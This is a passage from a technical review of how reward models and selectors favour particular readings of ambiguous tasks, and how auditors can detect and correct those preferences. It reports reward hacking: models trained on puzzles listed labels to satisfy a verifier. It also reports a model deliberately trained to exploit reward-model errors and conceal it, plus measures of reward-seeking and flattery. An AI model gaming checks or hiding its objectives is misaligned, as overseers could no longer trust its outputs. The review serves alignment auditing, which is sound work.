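The same process can remove a reading. Suppose the first step commits each solution to one reading, 5% of first steps follow the rarer one, and the search keeps 8 of 64. Even a verifier with no preference, which in effect keeps eight at random, will keep only the more common reading 66% of the time, since $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. If 64 complete solutions were drawn independently instead, they would include the rarer reading 96% of the time. Later steps can't restore a lost reading, because every continuation starts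 from a solution that survived.

If random pruning continues for enough steps, all the surviving solutions will follow one reading. The rarer reading takes over in about 5% of searches and disappears in the other 95%. This resembles genetic drift, in which a small population loses variants by chance. A verifier that prefers one reading would speed up this loss and make that reading survive more often. A final selector that compares the finished solutions may then find no disagreement about what the task meant, although the generator produced both readings. Search methods that can return to abandoned branches reduce this risk but use more computation.

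### When chosen outputs become training data

Selection has a more lasting effect if developers train the generator on the chosen outputs. Aminian and colleagues note that Meta further trained Llama 2 on answers chosen by best-of-N. If the selector always prefers one reading, and the trained generator exactly reproduces the mix of readings in the chosen outputs, each round raises the share of other readings to the power N. With four candidates per task, a preferred reading that starts at 5% of outputs grows to 19% after one round, 56% after two and 96% after three. A single choice among 64 candidates from the original generator would also yield the preferred reading 96% of the time, but after three rounds of training the generator produces it that often without a selector.

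Repeated training also amplifies small preferences. With a bonus of 0.5 and 64 candidates, a single selection raises a reading's share from 5% to 13.5%. If the generator learns to match the new share after each round and the scores otherwise stay the same, the share reaches 32% after the second round, 60% after the third and 83% after the fourth.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 for outputs with a certain trait and 0 for the rest, and let $\omega$ be an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before it. The trait's share $T$ then changes by

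$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to become more likely. A trait that the reward doesn't target can still spread if it often accompanies something the reward does target. The equation has a second term for traits whose measurement changes during training, but this term is zero for a trait that depends only on the text of the prompt and output, as a reading normally does.

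This means a reading can spread without any learned selector. Suppose correct programs for either reading of a task pass its tests, but programs that follow the rarer reading are simpler, so they have fewer bugs and pass 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. Training only on passing programs raises the rarer reading's share from 5% to 7.3% in one round, and to 75% after ten if the pass rates stay the same.

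Soubki and colleagues first tested their account in a simulation with 16 possible replies to each of 512 prompts. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. They measured deference to wrong suggestions by comparing how often the model chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested it with how often it chose that option when the prompt suggested a different wrong one. The sum of the estimated covariances closely tracked the measured changes in deference. This supports using the equation to follow a trait through training, but the trait was deference to a suggestion, not a choice between two acceptable readings.

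Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait. Such a method might help show whether a reading becomes more common because the reward model favors it or because it happens to occur alongside correct answers.

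A model might also learn to follow whatever it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that this tendency grew during the training of OpenAI's o3 (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*), but vigji (2026) could not replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, which studies training on logic puzzles, comes closest to measuring a change of reading. The models had to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the verifier checked only whether the output gave the right label for each example. Models trained against this verifier stopped looking for rules and listed the labels one by one. The verifier accepted both kinds of output. Because the instructions explicitly required a rule, the lists count as reward hacking. If the instructions had left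 open whether a list was acceptable, the same change would have been interpretation drift, and the verifier's results would have been the same.

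## How can a selector's preferences be found?

Since equally accurate verifiers can still choose different programs, an auditor looking for a preference has to hold correctness fixed and vary something else.

### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair audit, the selector chooses between two candidates that fit the explicit evidence equally well and differ in one respect. To learn whether a selector prefers programs that keep repeated scores, an auditor could have it choose between two such candidates, one that keeps repeated scores and one that does not.

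1. Collect several hundred tasks that, like "return the three highest scores", leave the treatment of repeats open.
2. For each task, prepare one program that keeps repeats and one that drops them. Both must pass every supplied test, and they should match in length, comments and coding style.
3. Let the selector score both programs. If it compares them side by side, randomise the order or, better, show each pair in both orders.
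4. Count how often the program that keeps repeats wins, with a tie as half a win.

If each pair of programs is shown only once, in random order, a judge that always chose the first program would score about 50%, the same as a judge with no preference. Showing each pair in both orders distinguishes the two judges.

A selector with no preference will rarely score exactly 50%. If the true win rate is $p$ and the audit uses $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the measured rate is

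$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 pairs and $p$ near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points. A selector with no preference would have a measured rate between about 45% and 55% in 95% of audits, so a measured rate of 55% is just enough to distinguish a preference from chance. If the true rate is 55%, about half of all audits would measure a lower rate and miss the preference. An audit needs about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%, about 195 for 60%, and about 4,900 for 52%.

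These figures assume independent pairs. If 400 pairs come from only 40 tasks, with ten similar pairs each, and results within a task have a correlation of 0.3, the audit is only as precise as one with about 108 independent pairs, and the standard error rises to 4.8 points. Testing many features also produces false alarms. Among 20 features that the selector ignores, an average of one will cross the 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests with 400 pairs, this raises the win rate needed from 55% to about 57.6%.

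The win rate measures how consistent a preference is, not how large. If a selector adds 0.01 to the score of every program that keeps repeats, those programs will win every perfectly matched pair. But in a real pool of 64 candidates, where scores might have a standard deviation of 1, the same bonus would raise that reading's share of the winners only from 5% to about 5.1%, by the formula for normally distributed scores. An auditor should therefore also record the average score difference and compare it with the spread of scores among ordinary candidates for the same task.

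An overall win rate of 50% can also hide two strong, opposite preferences. A selector might favor solutions that keep repeats in tasks about prizes and solutions that drop them in tasks about charts, which may be what users want. The auditor would see this only by splitting the results by type of task.

### Swapping the selector

Matched pairs reveal a preference, while a selector-swap test measures how often that preference changes what a user receives. The auditor saves the candidates for each task and has two selectors choose from them separately. Because both selectors see the same candidates, any difference in the answer comes from the selector.

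The chosen candidate, its reading and its correctness can change at very different rates, so it helps to count each kind of change separately. For example, when Zheng swapped the rule for combining step scores, the chosen chain changed far more often than its correctness did.

Suppose that in a test of 500 tasks, only 100 pools contain both readings, and the swap changes the selected reading in 30 of them. That is 6% of all tasks but 30% of those where a change was possible. As baselines, the auditor also needs to know how often a selector disagrees with itself when it runs twice, which can be substantial for an AI judge, and how often two random picks would disagree. If 30% of the candidates in a pool follow one reading, two independent random picks follow different readings 42% of the time.

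A swap test cannot detect a preference that both selectors share. Two reward models built on the same base model are therefore a poor choice, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models differ in values according to their base model. One way to find a pair that differs is token-by-token scoring, as in Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. The test also does not identify why the selectors disagreed. It works best for finding tasks where the choice of selector matters, which the auditor can then study with matched pairs.

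### Editing one feature at a time

Good matched pairs are hard to make. Without them, comparing the average scores of long and short answers in existing data may not isolate a preference for length, because the long answers may also be more careful. The usual solution is a counterfactual edit, in which a language model rewrites an answer to change one feature and leave the rest alone.

Language models asked to change one feature of a text do not always leave the rest alone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever change was requested. In one example, a film review full of typing errors had a reward of −7.6, and a rewrite requested only to avoid starting with a vowel scored −5.6. The reward rose because the typing errors were gone, but an auditor who overlooked this would conclude that the reward model penalizes opening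 vowels.

Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it started with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typing errors, so comparing them isolates the vowel, which has no effect. For an answer $y$ that has the feature, the estimate is

$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite without the feature, and $\mathrm{Re}(\cdot,1)$ puts the feature back. Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more errors, the simpler methods reported a growing effect of the vowel, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. On real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of averages did. They conclude that "length bias" may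 be mainly an artifact of the way people measure it.

The method provably gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the feature's effect. Rewriting a program to fit a different reading of the task could easily violate the first assumption. A model that changes a program to drop repeats might add a comment explaining why, but leave no such comment when it changes the program back.

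### A worked audit of five features

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to test for preferences about length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers and had three people judge each pair. They then tested three AI judges and four reward models trained on the same Skywork comparisons.

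Their skew rate is the share of pairs in which the selector chose the answer with more of the feature. Their miscalibration rate is the share in which its choice differed from the majority of the three people. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the selector chose the answer with more of the feature in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ record the human majority in the same way. Then

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

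The selectors chose the answer formatted as a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. People shared the preference for lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The AI judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A strong preference isn't necessarily a fault, so selectors need to be compared with people to tell which preferences are.

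A high miscalibration rate does not by itself show that a selector has a preference. Two people who each choose by an independent coin toss will disagree half the time, although neither has a preference. The reward models chose flattering answers no more often than people did, yet their miscalibration on those pairs was 40.6% because they disagreed with people about which flattering answers were better. People could also call a pair a tie, and the formula as written sets $h_i$ to 0 in that case. When people found two answers equal, a selector would therefore count as miscalibrated if it chose the wordier one but not if it chose the plainer one.

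With 100 pairs, the standard error near 50% is 5 points, so a result of 60.1% for length would be barely detectable in a single model. The gaps for flattery are much larger than chance would explain.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one answer used jargon, people had preferred the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the choices of a reward model. A slight imbalance in the training data may become a much stronger preference in the model trained on it. The edited pairs do not prove this, since people may also judge a feature differently when an edit makes it stand out.

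### Searching for preferences automatically

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had a language model read sampled answers with their rewards and suggest features that the high-scoring ones shared. Other models edited answers to add or remove each suggested feature, and the system kept the most promising suggestions, varied them and tested again. Wang and colleagues counted a feature as a bias if the reward model favoured it and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavoured it.

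This search was run on Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, with questions on 20 topics. After strict corrections for multiple testing and a manual check, 17 candidate biases remained, and 10 of them held up on new questions. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, which an auditor would be unlikely to think of testing. The search started from a sampled answer that contained a typing error. The first suggestion, typing errors in general, lowered the reward, but two rounds of variation later the search produced extra spacing, which raised it.

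The search also showed that, for questions about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers with specific, subtly false details. The AI judge preferred those answers only 15.6% of the time.

Some preferences appeared only on certain topics. List formatting changed the average reward by only 0.02 over a broad mixture of questions, but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

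The search has two limits that matter for tied candidates. In a test with artificially planted preferences, the language model usually proposed the right feature only if it was present in a fair share of the sampled answers and absent from a fair share. The search would therefore probably miss a reading that almost never appears. It also counts a preference as a bias only if the AI judge disfavours the feature, so it would discard even a strong preference between two readings that the judge rated equally good. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy point out that the same method can look for features that one model favours and another disfavours, without assuming that either is right. That would suit an audit of readings better, and could explain the disagreements that a selector swap reveals.

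*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to explain why one answer scored higher than another. To check an explanation, the researchers add the feature it names to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower that score. They require both results because a rewriter that improves every answer it touches would pass the first test but fail the second. For one reward model, 35.6% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, compared with 48.4% of the best trained explainer's, though the explanations that failed presumably sounded plausible too.

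An AI judge's explanations of its verdicts can also give clues to its preferences. *BiasScope* (2026) edits answers to provoke wrong verdicts, asks the judge to explain those verdicts, and has a second model name possible biases in the explanations. The paper then tests these possible biases, because a judge's explanation may not match its choice.

The labels in a test set can follow the same patterns as a selector's choices. *UNMASK* (2026) found that even in the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, an answer's length helps predict whether the benchmark labels it as better, with an odds ratio of 2.0. A selector could therefore do well on Ties merely because it has a preference about length. On another subset, which tests following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. *UNMASK* notes that these labels may follow no surface pattern, or may follow one that the method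 cannot express.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five strong reward models and still found preferences about length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found previously unknown preferences about the order of answers and the styles of particular models.

### Scores with labels

Some reward models break their score into named parts. ArmoRM gives each answer 19 scores, with labels such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. A small network weights them according to the prompt and adds them up. If the labels were accurate, an auditor could see from the weighted scores why one candidate beat another.

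An informal audit tested how often each of the 19 parts scored the answer that people preferred above the other one. It counted only 1 part as valid on 800 comparisons from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset, but 17 on RewardBench and 18 on comparisons built from HelpSteer2.

The contrast is real but smaller than these counts suggest. To pass on hh-rlhf, a part had to agree with people at least 65% of the time, a much higher bar than beating chance. With 800 pairs, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so depth (61.3%), truthfulness (59.9%) and honesty (56.8%) fell short of that bar but still did clearly better than chance. The audit cannot have applied the same bar on HelpSteer2, because its 18 valid parts there include verbosity at 57.8% and complexity at 60.5%.

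The verbosity part agreed with people's choices on 39.0% of the hh-rlhf comparisons. But it identified the more verbose answer in 95.0% of pairs whose human ratings differed by at least two points on verbosity and by at most one point on the other qualities. People choosing between ordinary answers weigh many qualities at once, so a part that measures one of them well may predict their choice badly.

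Even accurate labels may not describe separate preferences. The helpfulness and correctness parts had a rank correlation of 0.94 across answers. On about 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness part was right 67% of the time and the safety part 71%. The gap may be due to chance, but the safety part responds to helpfulness too. So an auditor who saw that the safety part had decided a choice could not conclude that safety was the reason.

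### Reading the internal state

Most reward models output only a single number, which they compute from a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the answer from the hidden state. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark with probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. None of the reward models tested ranked high on all six.

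A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the score may not depend on it. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, $h_1$ for correctness and $h_2$ for verbosity, and the reward is $r = h_1$. A probe could predict verbosity perfectly from $h_2$, yet changing $h_2$ would never change the reward. Probe accuracy alone can also be misleading. On the easier version of the complexity task, five of the 16 models in the main results scored exactly 90.9%. That would happen if 90.9% of the test answers had the same label and the probes always predicted it.

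Wang, Huo and colleagues also use the hidden state to look for preferences outside their six categories. They group known examples by label, find the centre of each group and measure how far a new answer lies from each centre. They suggest that if an answer is far from every centre, the reward model may be relying on an unknown preference. Discarding such answers while training a language model raised its win rate against the starting model from about 57% to 62.5%, whereas discarding the same number at random gave a win rate of 54.3%. The distance is therefore a useful warning, but it does not identify the preference, and an answer could be far from every centre just because it is unusual.

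Sparse autoencoders can suggest features without a predefined list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, many of which people can interpret. *SAFER* (2025) finds the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected answers, then keeps only those that GPT-4o rates as highly relevant to safety. An auditor studying preferences among readings could skip that filter and compare candidates that follow different readings. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so each score comes from a small number of features.

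A feature that differs between two candidates may explain the choice, but confirming this requires changing the feature and seeing the choice change. The approach also does not always work. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tried sparse autoencoders before settling on their search, and had less success with them than with the search.

### Concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers have taken similar methods further in chess, where strong players can check the results. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to look for human concepts in its network and tried to predict its value function from them. Early in training, the value function depended mostly on material, meaning the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important predictors only later. The human concepts did not fully account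 for the value function, and the study warns that its probes measure correlation, not causation.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, argue that a search limited to human concepts will miss any others that AlphaZero has learned. They searched its internal states for directions that correspond to plans over several moves. They kept a direction only if it contained information absent from human games and a second network could learn to use it. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, and all four got better at finding its moves in similar positions. In one position, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero retreated its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

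This is good evidence that people can find and learn a preference nobody had named, although four players is a small sample. The result also depended on conditions that few selectors meet. AlphaZero's search produces long sequences of moves to study, a large record of human games provides a comparison, and strong play confirms that an unfamiliar preference is worth learning. Novelty alone would not confirm this, because a reward model's preference for triple spaces would look just as novel in its internal representations.

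### Anthropic's auditing game

Audits are hard to test because nobody knows what a thorough one would have found. In 2025, Anthropic addressed this by giving a model a hidden objective for auditors to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher for containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. It began to exploit the other five as well, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models favour.

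Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 was invented. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies.

| Team | Access | What led to the invented documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders and prefilled replies | 31 |
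| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled replies and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | Not found | More than 70 |

In a prefilled reply, the auditor writes the opening words and the model continues. Team 3 wrote openings in which the model seemed to be making private notes, and it went on to mention reward models and a fictional Oxford study. The team never used the weights, so its main advantage over Team 4, which identified less than 15% of the behaviours, was probably access to the training data. The hours each team took don't rank the methods fairly, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by meaning could have replaced the feature that Team 1 used, though sparse autoencoders did better than such searches in some other cases.

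Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data. Two methods that had got the original model to reveal its objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts almost never worked on the new one. They found one sparse autoencoder feature that was active while the new model exploited many different errors, for example by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. In Llama before this training, the same feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text. They ran no auditing game, so it is unclear whether a team without inside knowledge would have noticed the feature.

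These exercises audit a model shaped by a selector's supposed preferences rather than the selector itself. A selector such as a reward model is easier to audit in some ways, because it can't conceal anything in conversation and an auditor can have it score any pair of texts. But three teams succeeded because the training data contained an explicit description of the answer, which the comparisons used to train a reward model lack. A trained generator's behaviour is also unreliable evidence about its selector, since Anthropic's model exploited five errors that its training never rewarded.

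### When nobody has listed the readings

An auditor who knows the possible readings can build matched pairs and measure the selector's preference between readings as precisely as the budget allows. Otherwise, the auditor has to find the readings first. For programs, a computer can do part of this by running all the candidates that pass the tests on many new inputs and grouping those that behave alike. An input such as the list 90, 90, 80, 70 would split the candidates into two groups, even if nobody had thought about repeats. If one group makes up 30% of the candidates but 55% of the winners across many tasks, the selector favours it or something that tends to accompany it. Matched pairs can then distinguish these explanations. A person still has to decide whether each group follows a legitimate reading or contains an error.

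For essays, plans or research, there is usually nothing to run, so a language model has to describe how the candidates differ. It may overlook the same ambiguities the generator did, especially if the two models are related.

Failing to find a preference is weaker evidence than finding one. If swapping selectors changes the reading in none of 300 randomly chosen tasks, the true rate of change is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce no changes only about 5% of the time. But a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 changed readings in a million similar requests. This limit also covers only changes that the auditor could recognise. Auditors can estimate how many preferences a method would catch by planting known ones, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did, but the estimate applies only to preferences like those planted.

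Comparing existing candidates cannot reveal a meaning that none of them follows, such as the second meaning of the flag in the scrolling-display task. An auditor could ask several models, or people who know the software, to list possible meanings before they see any patch. The auditor could then write a patch for each meaning and check which one the selector scores highest. This test would include meanings that the selector's own generator never produces.

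## How can a selector's preferences be changed?

Developers can change a selector's choices by giving it new evidence, writing down the criteria it should apply, retraining it on different data or editing its weights. These methods can target a particular preference, whereas softer selection and penalties for unfamiliar answers weaken all of a selector's preferences at once. A better benchmark score is only weak evidence that a targeted change worked. Comparing the selector's choices from the same candidates before and after the change provides stronger evidence.

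### An input on which the programs differ

For programs, the most direct new evidence is an input that makes tied candidates return different outputs. In the three-highest-scores task, both copies of a repeated value have to be among the three highest entries, as in 90, 90, 80, 70. The program that keeps repeats then returns 90, 90, 80, while the one that drops them returns 90, 80, 70. For 90, 80, 70, 70, both programs return 90, 80, 70.

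In *S*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such inputs. A language model writes some inputs, and the system runs every program on them and groups the programs that behave alike. For each pair of groups, the model then reads one program from each, writes inputs meant to separate the two, and picks the better program based on their outputs. The system returns a random program from the group with the most wins.

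The table gives the share of LiveCodeBench programming problems solved when each method chose among eight candidates. All four methods first filtered the candidates with the supplied tests.

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.3% |
| Generated tests | 42.3% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
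| AI judge | 42.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 68.6% |
| Distinguishing inputs | 44.5% | 58.3% | 57.3% | 69.7% |

Distinguishing inputs did best for every generator, though they beat the AI judge by an average of only 1.8 points, in a single run. Li and colleagues conclude that generated tests were no better than random choice, based on a reported average of 53.1%. But the four individual results for generated tests average 55.3%, 1.5 points above random choice.

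A generated test includes an expected output, so whoever writes it has to decide what the task means. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes a selector that pools the tests written for all the candidates and returns the program that passes the most. If ten tests use the input 90, 90, 80, 70, and seven expect 90, 90, 80 while three expect 90, 80, 70, the selector returns the program that keeps repeated values. It is taking a majority vote among the test writer's guesses about the task.

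A distinguishing input can be found without knowing the correct output, but someone must still judge which program's output is right. In the system that Li and colleagues built, a language model does this, and the choice of input could affect its judgment. For the list 90, 90, 80, the program that drops repeats returns only two values, which a judge might mistake for a bug. Adding 70 to the list avoids this problem because both programs then return three values.

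*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (Ouyang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that uses no language model after the candidate programs are written. The system finds inputs by coverage-guided fuzzing, which varies inputs automatically and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. It then groups the programs by behaviour and selects one by a fixed procedure.

The LiveCodeBench results show that using inputs on which candidates' outputs differ can improve the final choice when some candidates contain hidden errors. They provide little evidence about ties between different interpretations of a task, because the benchmark's tests had already fixed the right outputs.

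### Written criteria

A developer can also give the selector a rubric, a list of criteria that a good candidate should meet. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an AI agent explore a code repository and write a rubric of 13 to 26 items for each issue. The items cover whether a patch edits only what it needs to, does what the issue asks, avoids cheating (for example by weakening tests) and would run properly. A second model then marks each item as met or not, without running the patch. The score is

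$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the patch meets item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_i$ is 1, 2 or 3.

The next table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved when each selector chose among 16 patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, tests and reference patches, and GPT-5 did the judging.

| Selector | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
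|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| AI judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selector | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The selectors chose from the same patches, so the rubric changed the final choices, and it improved them as measured by the hidden tests. Selection with the rubric captured 63% and 56% of the possible gain over random choice, compared with 50% and 41% for the judge without a rubric. Access to the repository helped, since the solve rate was 4.0 and 1.4 points lower when Sonnet wrote the rubrics from the issue alone.

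A rubric can also separate patches that pass the same tests. One patch for the plotting library Matplotlib passed every hidden test but got a low score. It avoided a crash by returning a zero-size box whenever the renderer (the object that does the drawing) was missing. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review the rubrics' criticisms of such patches in a sample of 100 tasks. GPT-5 classed 54% of the criticisms as useful, mostly because the patch didn't fix the cause of the problem or handle an unusual case. The other 46% were of little use, for instance because the rubric required one particular fix. When the rubrics were used to grade the human developers' patches, they were sometimes stricter than the developers about where to make an edit.

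### Does a rubric remove the selector's discretion?

In the three-highest-scores task, the wording of the rubric affects how the choice between readings is made. If an item reads "returns repeated scores as separate entries", the rubric's writer has chosen the reading, and the grader only checks whether the program follows it. If the item reads "handles repeated scores correctly", the grader chooses the reading. If no item mentions repeats, an unrelated item may determine which program wins, such as one that asks for the simplest possible code. In a rubric with a total weight of 40, an item of weight 1 changes the score by only 0.025, but that is enough to decide between programs that score equally on every other item.

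Raghavendra and colleagues varied the rubric writer and the grader separately, using the Qwen3-Coder patches. The system solved about 54% of issues with rubrics from the best writers and about 43% with rubrics from the weaker Qwen3-32B, which is not far above random choice. Changing the grader from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting raised the result only from 52.6% to 55.0%, each with a margin of about 2.2 points.

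The comparison somewhat exaggerates the writer's influence. The graders all came from one family, while the writers differed much more. Qwen3-32B also produced a usable rubric for only 74.6% of tasks, and without one, every candidate scored zero. Still, graders had little room for judgment on individual items. When GPT-5 graded the same items five times, its marks varied on 2% of the items written by Sonnet and 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B.

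A rubric therefore moves most of the discretion to whoever writes it. This is still better than an unexplained score, because a person can read and correct the rubric before the system scores any candidate. But if a language model writes the rubric and nobody reads it, the choice still depends on the model's preferences.

Some reward models accept a written principle as part of their input, so a developer can change the criterion without retraining. However, the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested often failed to follow a standard named in the prompt. A developer should therefore test the model by having it score the same two programs under "list repeated scores separately" and again under "list each score once". If the model follows the principle, its choice will reverse.

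### Training on balanced pairs and ties

If longer answers win most of the comparisons in the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer length. One remedy is to add pairs that differ in length but are equally good, and label them as ties. If the two scores differ by $\Delta$, a suitable loss for a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. The tie label sets the target probability at 50%, so training shrinks any difference between the two scores.

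According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya and colleagues showed that training on ties reduces a model's overall reliance on irrelevant features. *Selective Tie Learning* adds a way to choose the most useful ties when the training budget is limited.

This approach suits features that should never matter, but it is less well suited to choosing between interpretations of a request. If a developer labels programs that keep repeats and programs that drop them as ties, the reward model learns not to favor either one. Something else, such as the wording of a comment, then determines which program the user gets. This makes the choice less predictable and no closer to what the user meant.

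Curating training data to remove a preference can also reverse it. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a right answer of about 171 words, a padded version of about 477 words, and a wrong answer of about 184 words. An older reward model picked the right answer over the wrong one more often when the right answer was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to avoid a preference for length, picked the right answer less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long right one. The curation is a likely but unproven cause, because the comparison was between different published models, not one model before and after curation.

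### Editing the weights

Editing a trained reward model avoids the cost of retraining. Fein and colleagues compare the average hidden state for long answers with the average for short answers to the same questions. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ in the model's internal space. They then remove that direction from every hidden state $h$ before the model computes its score:

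$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

They tested the edit on five reward models, each choosing among 64 answers. On GSM8K, the edit weakened the correlation between length and the scores used for selection, as intended. The average strength of that correlation within a question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, while average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach failed for agreement with the user, because an edit that made the models less willing to accept a user's wrong suggestion also made them less willing to accept a right one.

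### BiasReducer

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) corrects several preferences at once, selected for each new dataset. It changes only the reward head, the list of weights $w$ that turns the hidden state into a score.

The method first trains a small network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to detect seven attributes in the hidden state: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. The network has one output for each attribute. Training ties the length output, for example, to differences in word count and to rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer. An extra output absorbs changes that all rewrites share, to keep them out of the attribute outputs.

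Next, the method works out how to edit the reward head. For each attribute it computes a direction $C$, which describes how the hidden state varies with that attribute across ordinary answers. The new weights are

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose $w = (3, 1)$ and $C = (1, 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the new weights are $(1, -1)$, and the score no longer varies with the attribute along $C$. But the weight on the first number has also fallen from 3 to 1, which would do harm if that number carried information about correctness. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the weights become $(0, -2)$, and the original preference is reversed at half its strength. BiasReducer tries strengths up to 2 and keeps the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by more than two percentage points.

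BiasReducer selects edits for a new dataset without using data on which answers people preferred. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one, ranks them again by how much each edit would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. One version applies the top-ranked edit, and another combines up to four.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with two kinds of retraining. One adapts RRM, an earlier method that adds constructed pairs to counter the influence of irrelevant features. The other uses pairs in which a rewrite changed one of the seven attributes. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models on three sets of comparisons.

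| Method | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
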